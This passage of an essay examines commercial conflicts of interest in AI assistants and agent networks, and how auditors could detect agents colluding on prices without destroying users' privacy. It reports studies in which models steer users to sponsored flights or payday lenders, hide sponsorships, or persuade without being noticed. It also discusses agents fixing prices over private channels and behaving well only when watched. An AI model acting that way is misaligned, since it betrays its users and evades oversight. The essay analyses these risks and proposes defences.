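When two schools are nearly equal, a much smaller weight is enough to change the recommendation. If B were worth 99, the assistant would recommend it once λ exceeded 0.1. In a directory full of similar schools, a slight bias could decide most choices, although the client would lose little from each. Under this formula she never loses more than λ times the commission, so a cap on commissions would probably limit the harm.

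She can't see any of this. Her assistant names school B and gives accurate reasons, such as its small classes and its distance from the beach. To find the bias, she would have to know about school A, what it was worth to her and what B paid. She can't detect the bias from a pleasant week at B, because a school worth 92 is still a good school.

Someone with access to the vendor's system could test whether commissions affect its answers by asking the same question with and without the commission. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes an audit of this kind for travel sites. One language model, told the commissions, wrote a sales message, which was compared with a plain factual description of the same trip. A second model, playing the traveller, rated how each text came across, and a fixed rule turned the ratings into a decision to accept or refuse. The sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage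 points with one model as the traveller and by 3.5 points with another. The audit used 143 borderline cases in which a message could tip the decision, and no real travellers, so the figures don't show how much actual travel sites steer people.

### Experiments with sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as booking assistants. The travel company's instructions encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not order them to. The models could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

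In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, but on average the models failed to mention the sponsorship in 65% of these cases. Claude Opus 4.5, which had recommended the sponsor relatively rarely in the first test, failed to mention the sponsorship almost every time.

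Many models moved in the intended direction when told whose interests to favor, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer.

Wu and colleagues also fitted a formula similar to the one for the surf schools, with separate weights for the user's benefit and the company's income. Most models leaned towards the sponsored flight from the start, and they responded more consistently to the user's wealth than to the size of the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5, an old model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by only a few percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80.

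These models were therefore following a hint to favour sponsors, while taking into account what the user could afford, rather than weighing λ times the commission. A cap on commissions would hardly have changed their behaviour. A vendor could still write the λ formula into ordinary ranking software.

Maier and colleagues found that users could avoid most sponsored recommendations by simply asking for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. This reduced the share of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models, and from 45% to zero with GPT-4o. A company instruction to serve only the customer reduced GPT-4o's rate to 26%. The starting rate for the open models is uncertain because three models that classified the same replies put it at 47%, 65% and 71%, but the rate dropped under all three classifications.

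The request worked partly because it told the model to choose on price. Surfing companions have no price, and a table can include only the options that the assistant or the directory has found. The client also has to know to ask. In another test, the sponsors were payday lenders and the user was in financial distress. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 96% of theirs. These counts came from a keyword search, so they may include a few warnings against such loans.

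Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far people follow such advice in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a real catalogue, in which they had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". The last column of the table shows what share of the books participants named as promoted had actually been promoted, counting participants who noticed no promotion as zero.

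| How the shop promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

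Persuasion had a large effect compared with placement alone, which did little. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels could easily be chance, which weakens the case for any remedy that consists of telling the client about the sponsor.

The experiment doesn't show that the readers were worse off. Readers in the persuasion groups were about as likely to keep their book when offered a dollar for it as those who used ordinary search. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were presumably no worse than the others. But a sponsor with an inferior product has more reason to pay for persuasion.

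A captured marketplace can steer even a loyal assistant. In *CAVEAT* (2026), the agent worked only for the buyer. GPT-5.6 Sol, on its low setting, made the best purchase every time in an ordinary shop, but only 63.3% of the time once the shop placed its preferred products near the top of the results, even though the shop labelled them as sponsored. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its sales from 0 to 48 in 60 attempts.

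### Meta buys a directory

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was acquiring Moltbook and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr. It did not disclose the price, according to Associated Press' *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026). A month earlier OpenAI had hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, the software that most Moltbook agents ran on.

Meta seems to have been interested in Moltbook's directory of agents as well as its threads. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Meta snaps up AI agent social network Moltbook* praised the site's "always-on directory" for connecting agents. According to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*, Meta executive Vishal Shah said that Moltbook had established a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Existing users could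 keep using the site for the time being.

A restricted network needs a registry of this kind to keep out false identities, and whoever runs the registry decides who can be found. If Meta used it to connect its Muses, one company would supply the assistants, run the directory and earn its revenue from advertisers. Clients would have to trust Meta not to sell places in the directory, since nothing in the structure would prevent it. The purchase doesn't show that Meta intends to do so.

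### What OpenAI promises about ads

OpenAI, for example, tries to keep advertising and advice apart in ChatGPT. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, it promises "answer independence": ads do not influence the answers, are labelled and appear separately. OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and her earlier reactions to ads. Its help pages say that the system may also use her other activity in ChatGPT if she leaves personalisation on. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reports that advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks.

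According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI shows ads only on the Free and Go plans and excludes accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18. Users of the Free plan can opt out of ads in return for fewer free messages a day. US Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors (*Monetizing Intelligence*, 2026). Dots is available only on plans without ads, so its clients should see none for now.

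If OpenAI keeps to these terms, λ is zero for the answer itself, and the commercial interest is limited to the ads below it. This separation suits a chatbot that displays text. It is less clear how it would work for an assistant that acts, because an action such as making a booking has no separate place for a labelled ad.

ChatGPT's advertising business is also growing quickly. By 21 October 2026 ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In the same announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026), OpenAI mentions exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. In September it began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries*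 (2026). A sponsored agent that says whom it represents is an ordinary counterpart, like a shop assistant, but there would be a danger if a client's own assistant gave it preference.

### AI loyalty

*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) proposes holding AI assistants to a standard like the one for doctors and lawyers, who have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests first and handle conflicts of interest openly. Under this proposal, an AI system is loyal to the degree that its design minimises such conflicts, reveals those that remain and gives priority to the user.

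Under these criteria, designers should remove clear conflicts of interest, such as recommendations that earn the company money, and the system should prominently disclose any that remain. Users or auditors should be able to see what the system maximises, and preferably adjust it. In the surf school example, this would mean setting λ to zero or, failing that, showing it to the woman and letting her change it.

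Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough. They expect companies to bury the notice in terms that nobody reads or, if the law forbids that, to show notices so often that people dismiss them, as they do with requests to accept cookies. The labels in the e-book experiment were little more effective, though participants could hardly have missed them.

They also expect loyalty to give an assistant an advantage. People tell a trusted adviser more, so a loyal assistant would have better information and give better advice. This matters particularly on a network, where a match depends on what the client has been willing to reveal. But the advantage comes from being trusted, so a disloyal assistant has it too if nobody has discovered the disloyalty.

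The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that a perfectly loyal assistant whose client has booked two dinners for the same evening might delay the other guest's plane to resolve the clash. Aguirre and colleagues reply that true loyalty includes the client's regard for other people, with some hard limits for clients who have none. A network would depend heavily on those limits, because the two maths tutors' assistants harmed the pupils' families by being loyal.

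### The argument for agent advocates

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that the question of who controls an assistant comes before that of how it is designed. They start from the claim that today's platforms are self-serving go-betweens. A company such as Amazon or Google stands between two sides, decides what each can see and takes value from both. eBay, for example, blocks users from exchanging contact details so that they can't deal directly. An operator paid for each message would have the same reason to delay letting two clients swap phone numbers.

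They also argue that these companies, or firms hoping to replace them, will probably supply the first successful agents, because they have the users, the data and the money to buy challengers. This has been true so far, as Muse came from Meta and Dots from OpenAI.

They also argue that an agent would give such a company more power than a website does. Advertising on a website relies on guesses about millions of people and usually fails to persuade any given person, whereas an agent knows its client as well as a close friend does. As she leaves more of her shopping to it, she stops comparing products herself, and if she switched after several years, the new assistant would have to learn everything about her again. The e-book results lend this some support, since a persuasive chatbot swayed people far more than a sponsored ranking did, though the experiment didn't involve years of personal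 data.

The remaining premise is that a better alternative is feasible. An agent advocate would act only for its user and run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. If the woman and the man each had one, their advocates could deal with each other directly. The pair would still need a matchmaking service to find each other, but their advocates could watch it for unfair rankings and switch to another service.

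Because platforms have every reason to resist, Kapoor and colleagues call for three interventions:

- Governments should widen access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. A small company that builds on a platform's model can lose it when the platform changes its mind.
- Agents need open standards for communication and safety. These would include credentials that link an agent to somebody accountable, and independent clearinghouses that check transactions for fraud and collusion.
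- Regulators should stop platforms from blocking other companies' agents, and ensure that users can take their data with them.

The paper's weakest premise is that advocates are feasible. It concedes that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, that a company selling advocates could later turn them into platform agents, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. It argues that any movement towards advocates is still an improvement, which is reasonable but supports a more modest claim than the one in its title.

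The paper also understates the risk that clearinghouses would become platforms. It argues that each would perform a single function, whereas platforms bundle many. But a directory also performs a single function, and its operator can sell the top listings once everyone depends on it.

Advocates would also cut off advertising money that pays for other things. If the woman's advocate reads a free surfing guide and strips out the ads, somebody else has to pay for the next edition. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a conflict in which websites want agents to pass on their ads, the agents' vendors earn nothing by doing so, and users would rather not see them. It suggests sharing the revenue or legally requiring agents to carry the ads, but says neither would be politically easy.

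### The case for letting vendors earn from businesses

Vendors argue that ads make free assistants affordable to run. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad income at a rate of $1 billion a year and weekly users at more than 1 billion, which is less than $1 a year per user, including subscribers who see no ads. Ads presumably cover only a small part of the free plan's cost now, so the argument depends on ad income growing. The economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence* partly supports the vendors. When a regulator limits advertising, the platform changes its plans and has less reason to provide quality that ads would have paid for. A strict limit can therefore make the assistant worse for users, even though they see fewer ads.

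Disloyal assistants might lose customers to competitors. Maier and colleagues expect comparison services to appear, as they did for air fares, and to keep the sponsored markup down to roughly the cost of one more query, a fraction of a cent. This is plausible for flights, which anyone can look up, but much less plausible for introductions, because there is no public list of the people the woman might have met. Customers also won't leave over disloyalty they don't notice, and most of the readers persuaded to choose a sponsored book did not notice.

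An operator also needs income, because somebody has to check identities, read complaints and expel swindlers. It could charge members, but a fee that halved the membership would remove about three-quarters of the possible pairs. Clients might do better on a free network with some advertising than on an ad-free one with few members. This is a good argument for taking money from businesses, but not for selling rank. The operator could charge every business the same listing fee, whatever its rank.

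### What each remedy would change

| Remedy | Effect on the assistant | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | The vendor may not let its income affect advice | None, unless the law also binds the operator |
| Self-hosting | The client chooses the software and its instructions | None, and rankings may still be for sale |
| Open protocols and portability | Clients can change assistant more easily | Members can leave and still reach the people who stay |
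| Fees paid by clients | The vendor has less need of commissions | The operator has less need to sell rank or data |

A fiduciary duty would directly address the conflict of interest, but a court would need evidence that the vendor had broken it, and a client who sees only one recommendation has none. Enforcing the duty would probably require regular audits like Liu's, with the vendor obliged to give auditors access. The duty would also have to cover default partners and sponsored rankings that the vendor accepts from others, or the bias would move there.

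Self-hosting an assistant keeps its vendor out of the client's daily business. People can already do this with OpenClaw, but whoever supplies the model behind it, often Google or Anthropic, can still influence its answers. Kapoor and colleagues expect that running capable agents entirely on personal devices will remain impractical for some time. People have been able to host their own email for decades, but few do. *CAVEAT* suggests that even an assistant free of any vendor's influence can be swayed by a sponsored slot.

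Addressing lock-in takes open protocols as well as portability. If the woman can take her profile and reputation from the network of a million to the one with 50,000, she still leaves almost all her possible companions behind. If the two networks also accept each other's messages, she can reach the same people from either, and the $950 margin for exploiting her largely disappears. But each operator then has to admit people whom only the other has checked. A large operator could refuse on grounds of safety, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason.

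Fees change a vendor's incentive, but the vendor can still charge the client $20 a month and take a commission from the surf school. A fee therefore protects her only if the vendor also promises not to take both and there is some way to check that it doesn't. Fees also divide clients by income. Those who can afford them would get assistants that work for them, and advertisers would pay for everyone else's assistants, including the one used by the person in financial distress to whom the models recommended a payday loan.

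## Who may read the messages: privacy against oversight

A network seems unable to keep its clients' messages private without also hiding collusion, a problem the designers of background networking left unsolved. If many people can read what clients want and offer, companies, governments and stalkers can use that information to watch or exploit them, but if only the parties can read it, they can collude without anyone else noticing. For example, if the assistants of two maths tutors settle on a fee of $60 over an encrypted channel, the controls that hide the woman's hospital appointments will also hide their agreement.

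The argument leaves out the options between letting everybody read the messages and letting nobody read them. A network can let an auditor read one exchange in a hundred, let a judge open one log, or publish an average fee after three months. Some oversight doesn't involve reading messages. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe how regulators of electricity markets screen bids and prices for suspicious patterns, such as clustered prices. Parents could similarly notice that lessons cost $60 in one town and $45 in the next.

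Privacy and oversight still conflict, though less sharply. The parents' comparison can't establish whether the tutors made an agreement or merely copied each other's published fees. It would also miss the five café owners whose assistants warn each other about job applicants, because their conduct doesn't affect any public price. To find out about either, somebody has to read messages, including innocent ones, since nobody knows in advance which ones are innocent. A network can decide how much innocent conversation to expose for each ring it catches, and to whom.

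### Six possible readers

| Reader | Harms it could detect | New power it creates |
|---|---|---|
| The client | Disloyalty or carelessness by her own assistant | She keeps a record of what the counterpart disclosed |
| The operator | Patterns across many members, such as a swindler's repeated story | It can profile every member and sell what it learns |
| An outside auditor | Collusion, and favours the operator does for sponsors | Its staff can misuse messages, and thieves have a second place to look |
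| A regulator with cause | Whatever the investigation covers | The state can demand any message that the network has kept |
| An AI auditor that reports findings but not data | Any pattern it can recognise, across all messages | Whoever writes its questions can search everyone's conversations |
| The public, through aggregate figures | Unusual prices across a town or trade | Sellers can watch the market, and small groups may be identifiable |

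Borking and colleagues wanted agents to keep detailed logs so that users could review their behaviour. If the woman reads her log after buying the surfboard, she may discover that her assistant accepted the first price offered. But a tutor who reads his log finds that his assistant got him $60 an hour, and he has no reason to complain. A log is also weak evidence of commercial capture of the network, because it shows which schools the directory returned but not why they were listed in that order. The woman's log also includes the man's messages, so a jealous partner who gets into her account can read about both of them.

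The operator can compare exchanges that no single client sees all of, but it can hardly police its own dealings with sponsors. Idowu and colleagues recommend separating oversight from operation, so that the team that tunes agents for performance doesn't also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. An outside auditor provides this separation only if the operator can't dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome report.

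A regulator that may read messages only with cause reads the fewest, but it first needs grounds for suspicion, which often come from a participant. Idowu and colleagues recount that the manufacturer MAN revealed the European trucks cartel and escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion. A tutor who regretted the agreement could likewise hand over her own log in return for immunity, and the regulator would not have to search the logs of uninvolved clients.

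But her log would have to count as evidence, and good privacy engineering may prevent that. Dangol lists deniability among the properties a private channel between agents should have. Deniability means that no transcript of an exchange could prove to an outsider that a particular agent took part. If the man tells people about the woman's shoulder operation, she can plausibly deny that her assistant mentioned it. The second tutor can also deny the price agreement. Without proof, a regulator can't easily tell a real confession from one a tutor has invented to damage a rival.

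Another of Dangol's properties, unlinkability, requires a fresh identifier for every exchange, so an auditor can't tell that fifty short messages passed between the same two tutors. A network could compromise by giving each message a mark that only a regulator can check, but clients would have to trust the regulator not to use that power without good reason.

An AI auditor could examine every message inside a sealed system, answer a fixed set of questions, report how complete its access was, and delete the data. According to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has suggested that organisations may need a standalone system to monitor their agents' logs, interpret them and intervene. On a network between clients, the danger is that someone could change the questions. Replacing "which tutors discussed next term's fees?" with "which members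 are thinking of leaving their jobs?" would turn the auditor into a surveillance tool, and no outsider could see it being used that way. The network should therefore publish the questions, even if it keeps the answers confidential.

Even aggregate figures, which seem the safest option, can reveal information about individuals. If a town has two tutors and their average fee is $55, the one who charges $50 can work out that the other charges $60. The operator would need to withhold averages for small groups, but these are also the groups most able to fix a price.

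### What a random audit would catch

Suppose an auditor reads 1% of all exchanges, chosen at random. The chance that it reads at least one of a ring's *n* exchanges is

1 − 0.99*ⁿ*.

The chance that at least one exchange is read is 39% for a ring that needs 50 exchanges and 87% for a ring that needs 200. Idowu and colleagues favour including some random audits because agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

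An innocent client with 50 exchanges faces the same 39% chance of having at least one read, because the auditor selects exchanges at random. To have a 95% chance of reading at least one of the ring's 50 exchanges, the auditor would have to read about 5.8% of all exchanges, which would raise the innocent client's chance to 95% too.

The auditor also has to recognise what it reads. "Sixty is fine" might settle a fee in dollars or the length of a lesson in minutes. Idowu and colleagues warn more generally that messages between agents can carry a meaning that a reader misses. If the auditor recognises one in five of the ring's exchanges for what they are, the chance of detection becomes

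1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)*ⁿ*,

which is about 10% for 50 exchanges and 33% for 200. A fine deters colluders only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds their gain. For the smaller ring, it would have to be more than ten times what the ring earned.

The opposite mistake, flagging an innocent exchange, is likely to be more common. Suppose a network carries 500,000 exchanges a year, of which 500 belong to rings. An auditor who reads 1% of them sees about 5,000 exchanges, including five from rings, and recognises one of those five. If the auditor also wrongly flags 1% of the innocent exchanges, that adds about 50, so only one flag in 51 is correct. An AI auditor that read every exchange with the same error rates would find 100 of the rings' exchanges and wrongly flag about 5,000 others.

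The auditor could instead choose 1% of clients and read everything they exchange, which would make it easier to understand what they were doing. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for detecting collusion among AI agents, argues that auditors need to analyse messages and actions together. They also need to ask what would have happened if some agents had acted differently. For the tutors, this means comparing their messages with the fees they later charged, and estimating what each would have charged alone. But there is only a 2% chance that the auditor picks either of two tutors, and any innocent client it picks loses all her privacy.

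Choosing which exchanges to audit based on suspicion works better than choosing at random. Suppose a screen of public prices flags accounts responsible for 1% of exchanges. The auditor then reads 20% of those exchanges and 0.1% of the rest.

| Who exchanges 50 messages | Chance that the auditor reads at least one |
|---|---|
| A ring that the screen flags | Over 99.9% |
| An innocent client whom the screen flags by mistake | Over 99.9% |
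| A ring that the screen misses | 5% |
| An innocent client whom the screen doesn't flag | 5% |

The auditor now reads about 0.3% of all exchanges, less than a third as many as before, and most innocent clients are much safer. The harm falls mainly on the few whom the screen flags by mistake, so an operator should test the screen before acting on its results.

### What data protection law requires

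All of these readers except the public depend on somebody keeping messages, or at least letting an auditor see them as they pass. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits both by requiring organisations to use personal data only for stated purposes, and to use no more of it than those purposes need. *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes these two rules as especially important for agents, which draw data from many places and recombine it. The ICO also warns against defining purposes too broadly in order to cover open-ended tasks. A purpose such as "improving our members' experience" would justify keeping almost anything.

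Looking for price-fixing is a different purpose from arranging a surfing trip. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, explains that an organisation must tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose. The organisation also needs a legal basis. If it relies on its own legitimate interests, the processing must be necessary, and people's rights must not outweigh those interests. Using health data also requires an exception to the general ban on processing it. An operator that logged every conversation about injuries to catch a few tutors fixing prices would probably struggle to meet these conditions.

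The law also creates reasons to keep logs. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* points out that an organisation that can't reconstruct where data has travelled will struggle to show that it complies with the rules on purpose and minimisation. The AEPD says that logs allow audits and discourage abuse, but that they can turn into "hyper-surveillance" of users and that someone may later reuse them, for instance to adjust a language model.

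The AEPD advises setting strict retention periods for each category of data and adopting a selective "no log" policy. A component that serves many purposes, such as a shared language model, would record where a request came from and its type, but not its content. Each activity would keep its own log under its own rules. On a network, the operator's relay could record that two accounts had a scheduling exchange, while the messages stayed with the two assistants. This protects the content well but leaves the operator with metadata, which can itself be revealing.

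People can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them and have it corrected or, in some circumstances, erased. Under AEPD's guidance, designers must build these rights into an agent's memory and logs from the start. But if the man who was refused a flat asks what an encrypted network holds about him, an operator that can't read the messages can't search them for his name. If it could, it would find the former flatmate's accusation, and a full answer might expose the flatmate's private conversation.

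He may have nobody else to ask, because the GDPR does not cover what people do for purely personal or household reasons. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption* notes that the exemption ends once someone uses the data for a professional or commercial activity or makes it public. The flatmate will probably claim the exemption if he was only gossiping. IAPP's *Data subjects as controllers* describes a similar gap for chatbots. Someone who types about another person is often exempt, and in one German regulator's view the company behind the chatbot might not have to deal with the other person's request either. A network's operator would have a weaker excuse for refusing such a request if it stored readable messages about the person making it.

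The limits of the household exemption are uncertain. Lawmakers thought household activities were unlikely to cause significant harm, but van de Sloot observes in *Home is where the heart is* that ordinary people now have much easier access to data-processing technology. Having an assistant question sixty others on its client's behalf is very different from keeping a family address book.

Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* reports the ICO's view that organisations must still explain how and why they use people's data, even as agents communicate in ways that humans can't directly observe.

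The law also complicates the use of an AI auditor that never discloses data. As AEPD explains, the GDPR gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a tutor finds most of her pupils through the directory, expelling her because a program flagged her may be such a decision. AEPD expects a human reviewer to have the authority to change the outcome and enough information to judge it. The reviewer can't tell whether "sixty is fine" referred to money without reading the conversation, so the auditor has to release at least some messages in disputed cases.

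### Logging commerce more strictly than friendship

A network could keep fuller records of commercial exchanges than of social ones. Its operator might log the tutors' discussion of fees and keep no record of what the woman's assistant asked about Gokarna. This division roughly matches the one in the household exemption. It also focuses oversight on the exchanges where price-fixing happens and leaves out most conversations about health, family and friendship.

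Colluders would have a reason to call their exchange social. The operator could instead classify accounts, so that a tutor's business account always falls under the stricter rules, but two tutors who are friends could still collude through their private accounts. The network could also give social messages a fixed form with no field for prices, but this would make them less useful. Some exchanges, such as the sale of a used surfboard, fall between the social and business categories.

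A signed promise could supplement the logs. Idowu and colleagues describe certificates in which firms bidding for public contracts attest that they have not consulted their competitors. A firm that lies in a certificate is easier to prosecute, although the certificate can't stop firms from talking. If tutors had to sign something similar to appear in the directory, each would have a reason to check what her assistant had been discussing. Nobody else would need to see her messages unless someone complained.

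### Waiting before anyone reads

Delay can serve two purposes, one of which is to keep sellers from watching each other. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents only delayed or aggregated information about their competitors. By the earlier formula, a delay of seven weeks would be enough to undo a price agreement between two tutors with a weekly discount factor of 0.9. The delay fails if the tutors' assistants can message each other, and parents still need to see current fees.

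The other purpose is to protect clients from having their messages read soon after they are sent. The network could seal its commercial logs and let an auditor open them only after a year, when most plans and bargaining positions have lost their value. But a medical condition may stay sensitive for life, so the logs should leave it out. Waiting can also prolong the harm to victims. A family that overpays by $15 for a weekly lesson loses $600 over a 40-week school year before anyone looks.

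A sealed log with an exception would be better than a fixed delay. A regulator with evidence from a price screen or a confession could ask to open particular exchanges early. AEPD suggests that two different people check the results of automated processes that greatly affect people's rights, and a network could apply the same principle to opening logs. It might encrypt each exchange under its own key and divide that key between the regulator and an independent privacy body, so that neither could read anything alone and opening one exchange would not expose the rest. The two could still read everything together, but only one exchange at a time, and they could be required to publish how many they had opened.

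### Small circles of people who know each other

A network of twenty friends can manage with fewer records than one that introduces strangers, because reputation discourages some of the lying that an auditor would otherwise have to catch. If a man in the network lies to a woman about how well he surfs, her friends will soon hear of it, and he will have to face them again. But a leak can do more harm among friends. A colleague in her circle who learns that she is recovering from an operation might mention it to her manager, while a stranger in another city would have little use for the news.

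Friendship among a network's members protects outsiders much less than it protects the members. Idowu and colleagues note that collusion is easier when a small set of actors deal with each other repeatedly and can observe each other's behaviour. That is true of a group of friends, and also of all the maths tutors in a small town. A network with no logs may be reasonable for twenty people who surf together, but if the twenty sell the same service to the same families, their trust in one another is a reason for closer oversight.
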